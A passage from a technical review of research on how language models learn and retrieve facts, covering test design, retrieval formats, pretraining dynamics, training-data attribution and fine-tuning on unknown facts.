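SLiCK also misses some of what a probe might find. It measures what a model can produce under one family of prompts, which is mostly what "prior knowledge" means in experiments on known and unknown facts. Sun and colleagues' keyword probability is narrower still, since it covers only one word in one context.

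### A ladder of tests for one fact

After training, a researcher can test a model's knowledge of the same fact in increasingly difficult ways. Suppose a model has trained on a text stating the invented fact that the Velmark Bridge closes to lorries at 9 p.m.

| Test | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim completion | "The Velmark Bridge closes to lorries at" | Recall of the trained sentence |
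| Paraphrase | Until what time may heavy goods vehicles use the Velmark Bridge? | Recall under new wording |
| Reversed question | Which bridge closes to lorries at 9 p.m.? | Recall of the name from the time |
| Application | A lorry driver will reach the Velmark Bridge at 10 p.m. What should she do? | Use of the fact without a direct request for it |
| Combination | The only road from Marrick to Stoll crosses this bridge. Can a lorry make the trip at midnight? | Use together with a second fact |
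| Unrelated questions | When does the Tarn Tunnel close? What is the capital of France? | Whether other answers have stayed the same |

For the combination test, the second fact should also come from training. If it is given in the question, as it is here, the test is closer to an application. To measure spill-over, a researcher should include both near unrelated questions, like the one about the tunnel, and distant ones, like the one about the capital. Sun and colleagues' priming score measures spill-over of the distant kind. The ladder leaves out retention and robustness, which need separate tests.

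A model can also pass one test of a fact and fail another. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions about encoded facts but 74 per cent of reversed ones. When the reversed questions were multiple choice, they were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could often pick out a name that they could not produce, so whether they count as knowing the reversed fact depends on the type of question.

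### When a statement works and a list does not

A small change of format can matter more than the wording of the paraphrase test suggests. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained models in two stages on invented countries and capitals, mainly using Pythia-410M, a small research model with 410 million parameters. In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms: a label followed by a colon, a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction to name the capital. Both copies were trained on the same number of tokens.

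In the second stage, both copies trained on the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Each fact appeared about eleven times among passages of ordinary text. The researchers then tested 300 of these facts in eight forms. The figures below show the share of answers that were exactly correct, averaged over eight runs.

| How the test requests the capital | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
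|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The model trained only on statements completed the trained sentence almost perfectly but never produced the capital when prompted with a list item. Neither model was trained on list items in either stage. Both also learned the new facts about equally well by finer measures, such as the loss on the answer's first token. The difference in the last row must therefore come from the first stage, before either model was trained on the new countries.

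Training on the statements for 4,800 updates instead of 1,200 did not help, and accuracy on the list form was still 0.000 in every run. Accuracy depended on how the request ended. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised it to 0.948. Across 16 forms, average accuracy was 0.02 when only the last word before the answer matched the trained sentence and 0.97 when the last four tokens did. Placing an unrelated passage before the request made little difference.

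The earlier five-form training evidently taught the model something about requests, and the facts in it mattered much less. When Jang and colleagues paired the countries in the first stage with the wrong capitals, list-form accuracy on the new facts still reached 0.639, and when they used currencies instead of capitals, it reached 0.900. With no special first stage, writing just 5 per cent of the new facts in the five forms raised list-form accuracy on the rest to 0.381, while writing the same share as paraphrased statements raised it only to 0.003.

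To find out what had changed inside the model, they examined the activations just before the answer, which they call the context state. In the model with five-form training, a list request and a statement about the same country produced similar states. In the other model, the two states became less similar in the later layers. Replacing the list request's state with the statement's at one early layer raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. A state from a statement about a different country worked nearly as well, so the inserted state was not simply supplying the answer. Random activations of the same size had no effect. At the very first layer, the swap amounts to replacing the colon with "is", which makes that part of the result less remarkable.

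In a further experiment, researchers changed the context state while the model trained on the same statements, by shifting its activations towards those that other request forms produce. They then removed the shift and tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after training without the shift and 0.100 after training with a random one. This is good evidence that the state present while a model learns a fact affects how it can later retrieve the fact. It also fits the similarity account, in which training on a statement improves the answer to a list request only if the model processes the two in similar ways.

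The size of the effect depends on the model. After the statement-only history, Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list form, whereas Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.048. These are small models without instruction training, and the facts come from rigid templates. A large model that has answered requests in every common format would probably show a smaller gap. The experiment still shows that prior knowledge includes ways of responding to a request, which can determine whether a model appears to have learned a new fact.

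### Floors, ceilings and held-out facts

A test score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model trained on a text about a real event may answer questions about the event correctly because it had already learned the answers from other texts. Researchers call this contamination, and many avoid it by using invented facts.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a set of invented facts for such tests. They had GPT-4o write 100 short premises for fictional events and expand each into a fact sheet of people, places and dates. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents from each sheet in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents. Invented facts can sometimes be guessed, so the researchers had GPT-4o try the questions without the documents. They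 removed the questions it could answer and exact duplicates, which left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions.

The baseline is the model's score before it is trained on the fiction. On a multiple-choice version of these questions with four options, guessing should score 25 per cent on average, but Llama-3.1-8B's baseline was about 31 per cent. Many wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including some that asked for a person. The researchers also trained a model with the same settings on ordinary web text alone, and its score did not improve, so further training in general cannot explain any gain after training on the fiction.

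For a ceiling, one can place the text in the prompt, as O'Neill and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues did in their comparisons. If the model still can't answer, the question may be faulty or the reasoning too hard, and failure after training says little about learning. With both limits in hand, one can express a result as a share of the possible gain:

(score after training − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

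If a model scores 45 per cent after training, with a floor of 30 per cent and a ceiling of 75, it has made a third of the possible gain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions with the documents at hand, but they did this to screen the questions, and GPT-4o's score can't serve as a ceiling for a much smaller Llama model. Their trained models levelled off at around 50 per cent. The researchers suspect that some questions had several acceptable options, in which case even a model that had learned the documents perfectly would not have scored 100 per cent.

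Testing a model on held-out facts is perhaps the most revealing control. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the documents for two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them. Accuracy rose 13.4 points (from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent) on questions about the trained events, and 12.9 points (from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent) on questions about events the model had never read about. The half-point difference between these gains is well within chance for samples of this size.

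The model seems to have learned mainly what answers in this fictional collection tend to look like. Without the held-out events, its gain of about 13 points would have looked like new factual knowledge. Some of the gain came from the model no longer choosing "Western and Eastern". The events may also have overlapped more than the researchers intended, but simple counts of shared words and names did not explain which held-out questions improved.

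### Memorising a text and memorising its facts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the same dataset to separate memory for text from memory for facts. To test memory for text, they gave models the beginning of a document and checked whether they reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. Before training, the models almost never did. As the training documents were repeated, the models began to reproduce their endings, but still almost never those of held-out documents.

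During training, the loss on held-out documents first fell along with the loss on the training documents, then rose. While both were falling, the model was learning something that carried over to new text. Afterwards, it increasingly learned the exact wording of the training documents. The researchers kept fiction to 5 per cent of the training mix because at 50 or 100 per cent they saw verbatim memorisation with no phase of generalisation.

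The fact sheets, which list the facts in a plain, structured form, gave the clearest contrast. Models memorised them, with a training loss close to zero, but improved less on the questions than models trained on the varied documents. There were far fewer sheets than documents, so each sheet was repeated more often. Because the experiment didn't separate the effect of format from those of repetition and variety, it doesn't prove that lists are a bad format. But it does show that a model can recall a text almost perfectly and still have little usable knowledge of its content. Models also improved almost as much on held-out events as on trained ones, so even the better results with documents are weak evidence that the models learned individual facts.

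The researchers also measured the loss on TriviaQA, a set of questions about the real world, to check unrelated knowledge. The loss did not improve and in some cases got slightly worse. The same happened with web text alone, so the fiction probably did not cause this.

### Checking the grader

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as correct. Exact matching never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some correct ones. When Gekhman, Yona and colleagues inspected 100 answers that it had rejected, 90 were wrong, 6 paraphrased the correct answer and 4 were either more specific or more general than it.

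Many studies use a second language model as a grader instead. Calderon and colleagues compared graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, which agreed 98.2 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, but both graders can be wrong when they agree, so a sample graded by people is a better check. The researchers also used Gemini-2.5-Pro to help write the questions and included it among the models tested, which could have biased the results. They reduced this risk by checking the facts and questions by hand, and discarded fewer than 2 per cent.

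The effect of a grading error depends on the measure. *Inside-Out* includes a strict version of K that counts a fact as known only if every right answer outranks every wrong one. A single mislabelled answer can therefore make a fully known fact count as unknown, whereas it would hardly change an average over many pairs of answers.

### Common errors of inference

A model may have encoded a fact that it fails to recall, and the most common mistake is to treat the failure as absence of knowledge. The list-item result shows this for newly trained facts, and Calderon and colleagues found something similar for old ones. When allowed to produce intermediate text before answering, which they call thinking, models designed to do so recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that they had not encoded.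 *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the researcher supplies the first token of the correct answer and sees whether the model can finish it. Because a first token may make the answer easy to guess, the researcher also tries wrong first tokens that are equally probable and begin answers of the same type.

A correct answer after training doesn't always mean that the training taught the fact. A WeaklyKnown fact may become the top answer because fine-tuning made the model better at answering questions of that kind. Testing the model before training helps, but recording only its top answer isn't enough, because a WeaklyKnown fact would then look entirely new.

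Success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on another. A model may choose the right answer on a multiple-choice test because the other options are implausible, and a probe may find a fact that never affects what the model writes. Neither result shows that the model could use the fact to give advice.

Studies often use the same word for different measurements. A fact could be Unknown under SLiCK because the model never gives it in answer to short questions, yet count as encoded in Calderon and colleagues' test because the model can supply it when given the original article. Two experiments on how models learn "unknown" facts may therefore disagree only because one trained models on facts they had never encountered and the other on facts they held but could not recall.

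## Evidence from pretraining: when facts form and which texts they come from

Models acquire most of their facts during pretraining, from text that nobody has sorted into known and unknown. To study this in a controlled way, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The researchers took checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and resumed pretraining on the original data, but replaced a small part of it with passages containing invented facts.

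One passage described the fortieth government of Mars and the reforms of its leader, Zorgon. For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 test sentences and measured the probability the model gave to the last few words. Five came from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several statements. Some models saw the same passage ten times, once every 100 updates. Others saw ten paraphrases of it at the same intervals, and others saw the passage only once.

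The log-probability of the correct ending rose within several updates of each exposure, then fell until the next one. It rose most for sentences taken from the passage, less for paraphrases and least for combinations. Because the model lost only part of each gain before the next exposure, the gains added up.

To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated R, the share of the total gain that remained t updates after the last peak. It fell roughly as

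R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

They call this a power law, though the equation describes a logarithmic decline. The model loses as much of its gain between the 10th and 100th update as between the 100th and 1,000th. At the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, the constant a for sentences from the passage was 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.21 after training on paraphrases. Copies produced larger gains at first, but by the end of the experiment the two methods had reached a similar level.

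Chang and colleagues extend the fitted line to the point where R reaches zero. They infer that a fact must recur before that point, or the model will lose each gain before the next exposure and never learn the fact. This could explain why models know little about rare topics, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not test facts at such long intervals.

Later checkpoints gained no more from each exposure than earlier ones, and this is the finding that fits least well with the idea that knowledge helps learning. The last checkpoint had been trained on almost nine times as much text as the first and presumably contained more knowledge about governments, reforms and planets, but this did not help it learn about Zorgon. Differences in learning rate don't explain the result, which was the same when all the checkpoints were trained at one constant rate. However, the 7B model gained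 more than the 1B model.

The finding refutes the simple view that any additional knowledge makes any new fact easier to learn. It is weaker evidence against the schema account, which predicts a benefit only from knowledge that the new fact fits. A fact about a Martian government may fit what a model knows after 1.5 trillion tokens no better than what it knew after 170 billion. The measure is also the gain in log probability, so doubling a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts the same as doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2. A later checkpoint that started from a higher probability could therefore reach the correct answer sooner with equal gains. The comparison also would not have shown any benefit that comes in the first 170 billion tokens. The earliest 1B checkpoint learned much less steadily than the later ones, so a model may need some minimum of pretraining first.

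Small gains in the probability a model assigns to a fact can add up to correct answers. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, including texts about invented entities. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared to keep that probability near a target. By the end of training, the model answered 25 per cent of questions about these facts correctly. Ordinary pretraining does not adjust how often a fact appears according to how well the model has learned it.

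### Does long training make learning harder?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that late OLMo checkpoints learned new facts worse than early ones. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, a part of the network in which much factual knowledge seems to reside. Such a layer computes

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

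The rows of V are stored vectors, and f(xKᵀ) determines how strongly each of them contributes to the output for input x. Kim and colleagues averaged the sizes of these contributions over about 2,000 texts, turned them into shares pᵢ and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

They call the sum of H over all layers *knowledge entropy*. If a layer has four vectors that contribute equally, H is 1.39. If one supplies 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each, H is 0.17. A low H therefore means that a layer relies on few of its vectors. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in both the 1B and the 7B model.

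The researchers then trained the checkpoints on biomedical abstracts mixed with invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset. Late checkpoints learned less about the invented facts and lost more of their performance on six general tests. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations don't show that knowledge entropy affects either one, because any two quantities that change steadily during pretraining will be strongly correlated.

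Kim and colleagues therefore also intervened on the final checkpoint, scaling up the weights that control the less active half of the stored vectors. The altered model learned more and forgot less, while making those vectors less active had the opposite effect. This is better evidence that inactive vectors matter. But the model with the scaled-up weights still learned less well than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, so low entropy can't be the whole explanation.

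Kim and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues' study among evidence that models struggle with new knowledge late in pretraining, although that study found no such decline. Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining on familiar data, while Kim and colleagues moved the models to a new domain and trained every checkpoint at the same learning rate. Since OLMo's learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, restarting at that shared rate probably disrupted the final checkpoint more than earlier ones. Models late in pretraining may be worse at adapting to a new body of text but no worse at learning an isolated fact in a familiar one.

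Later work supports a decline, though in larger models it followed an initial improvement. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. The smallest model became slower at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first round. An 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh round, and the largest improved by more than 1.5 per cent before it began to decline. The three smallest models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so switching between languages does not fully explain the decline.

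The decline started later in larger models, approximately according to

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training before the decline. For a model of one billion parameters, this gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion about 9 trillion. Both figures go far beyond the sizes tested. The second is consistent with Chang and colleagues' result, as their latest 7B checkpoint had read only 1.5 trillion tokens. It doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues saw a decline in a 7B model well before 9 trillion.

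The causes are also uncertain. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the number of inactive units grew in some models, much as Kim and colleagues' account would suggest. But the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese without a further increase in inactive units. Their test measured how well models learn a language, which may differ from how well they learn individual facts.

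Comparing checkpoints can't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because a later checkpoint has more knowledge and its weights have also been trained for longer. The added knowledge could help learning while the changes in the weights hurt it, so a flat result like Chang and colleagues' might come from two effects that cancel out.

### The plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens earlier in training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained small models from scratch, mostly with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program inserted these into varied sentence templates. The researchers tested the model on each person's facts using templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reproducing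 a memorised sentence.

The models learned in three phases. First they learned how common each value was, for example how many people came from Shanghai. This let them predict as well as possible without having learned anything about individuals. Their performance then stayed at that level for a long time, even though the training text repeated the facts. Finally they began to connect names with attributes, and accuracy rose.

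The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. According to the fitted curve, the plateau ended after about 0.43 · N^0.81 updates for N people, so ten times as many people made it about six and a half times as long. With more people, each person appears less often, and the model has less evidence that an attribute belongs to a particular name.

Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to attention, the mechanism by which a network uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", the model has to combine the parts of the name, look up what it has stored about that person and bring the birthplace to the end of the sentence. The weights that do this are called a recall circuit. Until this circuit forms, an error in the predicted birthplace does little to change the weights that process the name. Much of the correction goes to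 irrelevant words instead, so learning is slow.

They tested this by training a new model from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those of a partly trained model. Patterns taken from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns taken from after the plateau removed it altogether. Patterns from the start of training were worse than untrained ones, probably because at that stage the model attended to the type of attribute and neglected the name.

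This is strong evidence that earlier learning can speed up later learning, though the benefit here comes from a learned way of retrieving facts rather than from the facts themselves. The result resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that practice with different forms of request made new facts easier to retrieve. It is also a concrete example of the long plateaus that Saxe and colleagues found in deep linear networks.

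An uneven distribution of people shortened the plateau. The researchers made the person at rank r appear in proportion to 1/r^α, so that everyone appears equally often when α = 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. Seeing a few people often let the model build its recall circuit sooner, and the circuit then worked for the others. But after the plateau, the model learned facts about the rare people more slowly. With too much imbalance, it probably overfitted to the most common people.

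The best schedule started with a subset of the people and then trained on everyone equally. Models trained this way ended up with more knowledge than models that saw one fixed distribution, especially when there were many people. This benefit came from the order of the texts, which makes no difference under Bayes' rule.

In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the people at regular intervals and found that new ones became easier to learn as training went on. Chang and colleagues found no such improvement, but the two results may be compatible. A model that has read 170 billion tokens of varied text probably already has a recall circuit, so if that circuit brings most of the benefit, later checkpoints have little more to gain. The replacement people also had the same six attributes as the old ones, so they fitted the model's existing knowledge far better than Chang and colleagues'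 government of Mars did. But fine-tuning a finished model on new people alone quickly damaged its knowledge of the old ones.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes learning in Chang and colleagues' experiment as gradual. This need not contradict evidence of a plateau, because log-probabilities can rise in small steps for a long time before the correct answer becomes the most likely one, and a model that already has a recall circuit would show no plateau. Natural text may still produce plateaus for other skills, as Zucchet and colleagues suspect, though their experiments used only templates and small models.

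### What frequency can show

Researchers can control how a model encounters invented facts, but these make up a tiny part of what it learns. For real facts, they can count how often each one appears in the training data and compare the counts with the model's answers. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for two sets of quiz-like questions. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

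The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. The count is only a rough measure of relevance. When the researchers read a document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful.

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People did best on questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. But these people could read the necessary text, so the comparison does more to rule out confusing questions than to rule out facts that are hard to memorise.

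To test causation directly, the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large web corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on the affected questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small for questions that had few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either. The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer updates, which probably accounts for a little of the drop in accuracy.

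The deletion shows that models need relevant documents, but not why those documents help. Compared with a rare fact, a frequent one is also worded in more ways, repeated at shorter intervals, and surrounded by more text about the same people and places. A model trained on 10,000 documents about Dante and Florence has had many chances to learn his birthplace, but it has also learned about his exile and his city's politics, which might make the birthplace easier to learn. Deleting all the documents removes both the repetitions and the related knowledge. Separating their effects would require keeping the number of statements of a fact constant while varying what else the model has learned about its subject.

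Comparing models trained on different corpora does not help much either, because a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97.

Their forecast about model size has held up less well than the correlation. They extrapolated that models might need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. In Calderon and colleagues' more recent tests, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded nearly all the facts from little-read articles but often failed to recall them. The tests differ, so this result doesn't refute the forecast outright, but it suggests that models have often stored rare facts and have trouble retrieving them.

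Frequency is also related to how a model organises its knowledge. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one from countries to their largest cities. Suppose a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Between the musician's name and the answer lies a long series of nonlinear calculations. For some relations, however, a single linear formula is a good approximation:

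o ≈ Ws + b

Here s stands for the activations at the subject, Miles Davis, and o stands for the activations from which the model predicts the object, the trumpet. The same W and b must also work for other musicians. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the activations for one subject, then checked whether the model gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar".

The quality of the formula had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. It was reliably high once the average count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These counts are averages over a relation, so they don't mean that a model needs to see each fact a thousand times. Some relations had good formulas even below these thresholds.

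The thresholds were about the same at every stage of pretraining. A relation that reached the necessary count early had a good linear formula early, even though the model as a whole was still weak. As in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the number of encounters mattered more than how much other text the model had been trained on. Such structure may help later learning, since Mehri and Schütze found that facts which are linearly readable before fine-tuning support generalisation afterwards. Frequent facts could therefore form linear structure that helps new facts to generalise, but the two studies measure linearity differently, and neither tested both steps together.

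### Influence functions

Counting names finds texts that mention a fact, but the model may have learned the fact from other texts. Training-data attribution tries to find the texts it learned from. The best-known tool for this, the influence function, estimates how much a model's answer would have changed if one training text had been given slightly more weight.

The direct method would be to remove the text, train the model again and compare the answers, once for every text in the corpus. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone. It starts with the gradient of the loss on training text z, which shows how the text pulls on each weight. It then estimates how far the final weights would move if this pull became a little stronger, given that all the other texts pull as well. Finally it works out how much that movement would change the loss on the answer z′. Sindlinger,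 Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that removing z would make the answer less probable. Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the same kind of gradient similarity that determines how one training step affects another answer. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the total loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and the gradient for the answer is (1, 1). Text A has the gradient (2, 0) and text B has (0, 1). A scores 2 and B scores 1 on similarity alone. Dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 0.2 and leaves B's at 1, because training on the other texts would largely undo A's effect.

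The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the curvature is positive in every direction. Large networks rarely meet this condition, and the usual corrections change what the score estimates. Computing H is also infeasible for a large model. With seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it and often compress the gradients as well.

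Even a perfect calculation of the effect of removing one text could mislead. If a thousand texts say that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each seems unimportant even though the model learned the fact from them together. The effect also varies by chance between training runs.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply such an approximation to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team inspected the highest-scoring texts and found that surface features often mattered more than meaning, though in larger models the influential texts shared more abstract features with the answer.

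In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues distinguish factual documents, which state an answer, from procedural ones, which show how to reach such answers, for example by working through a similar calculation. They argue that reasoning depends on procedural knowledge. If so, a text can contribute to an answer it doesn't contain, and how often a fact is stated is a poor guide to what a model needs for reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for the factual questions in this work, a supporting document was among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases, with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters.

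*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, a method for estimating which training texts influence a model's answer, and compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 was better at finding texts that state a fact, but those texts did not necessarily have the most effect on the model's answer. The most influential texts and those stating the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

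### Removing the texts and training again

None of these results shows whether the highest-scoring texts taught the answers. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small GPT-2-style models. One model in each pair trained on a full corpus, and the other trained on the same corpus without the sentences containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good influence method should rank them highly.

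For facts, the researchers used a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a learned fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. The first model, trained on the full corpus, knew 20.5 per cent of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in it, or about 660. The second, trained without the sentences that seemed to teach these facts, no longer knew 261 of them but still knew roughly 400.

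Some facts must have survived because the filtering program missed some references to a place or person. Others could be good guesses. The model has to rank candidate answers, and one that has learned which surnames are Polish can guess a birthplace better than chance. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Christoph and colleagues likewise attribute recall without direct evidence to common answers and transfer from related facts. If that is right, prior knowledge supplies some of the facts that a model appears to have learned from text. The second model also got some facts right that the first had got wrong, so part of the difference between them may be noise.

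The researchers then looked at the 261 facts and similar cases from their other corpus. The best method's ten highest-ranked sentences included one of the right kind at most 26 per cent of the time for Wikipedia and 35 per cent for the other corpus. With an approximation called K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Sentences with one name are much more common and could teach the model which answers are likely in general. But some of their high scores were an artefact of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives extra weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

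Influence methods did better on some grammatical patterns than on others. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten training sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern. For reflexives like "himself", at most 30 per cent did, while keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". A low percentage can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model learned the pattern from indirect evidence.

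The models in this test trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained each one only once. They searched a sample of five million sentences plus the relevant sentences for each fact, so they could have missed influential texts elsewhere in the corpus. Larger models may use their training text differently, as the results on abstraction suggest, but retraining them to test this would be very expensive.

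Influence scores also describe a finished model, whereas the value of a text can depend on when the model reads it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the texts that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, for example, repeating a few people's biographies helped the model build its recall circuit, but continuing to repeat them after the plateau would have slowed its learning about everyone else.

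## Fine-tuning on facts the model partly knows or does not know

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control than pretraining. They can test the model on each fact beforehand, decide how many unknown facts to include, and track both known and unknown facts through training.

### Known and unknown facts in one training set

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues used their SLiCK labels to examine whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more, meaning that it produces more fluent but false statements. The people who write the training answers may include such facts, and training on them could teach the model to answer even when it has no relevant knowledge.

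The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-M on questions about 12 relations, such as where a place is. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share of Unknown facts. They then tested the model on other questions about the same relations. The training set didn't contain the answers, so the model could answer only from what it already knew, and they treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

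PaLM 2-M learned the Unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training set. By then it answered most of the known training questions correctly, but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs it answered all of them correctly. The model could therefore store facts it had shown no sign of knowing, which counts against an extreme reading of the strong claim. The difference in speed is less surprising, because a model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly before training.

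Unknown facts reduced test accuracy mainly late in training. The researchers removed these facts from each training set and trained again on the remaining ones. At the early peak in accuracy, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown facts were clearly less accurate than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Models trained without them lost little accuracy between the peak and the 50th epoch, so long training alone can't explain the other models' decline.

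A linear formula fitted the results well, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and Unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the facts are known and half Unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 per cent, and one that has learned both halves about 36.4 per cent. For seven relations that were absent from training, the coefficients on K and U were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore lead to wrong answers about who founded an organisation, but this effect is less than half as large as the effect on relations that were in training.

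Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one SLiCK class at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the whole test set and on its HighlyKnown questions alone.

| Training facts | All questions, early peak | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, early peak | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
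| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The best training facts were those the model knew imperfectly. Training on MaybeKnown facts instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent at the early peak. One likely reason is that a model has little loss on an answer it already gives every time, so training on that answer changes little, whereas training on a MaybeKnown fact corrects remaining errors and strengthens what the model has partly learned. The natural mix did almost as well at the peak, so a training set may need some MaybeKnown facts but not have to consist entirely of them.

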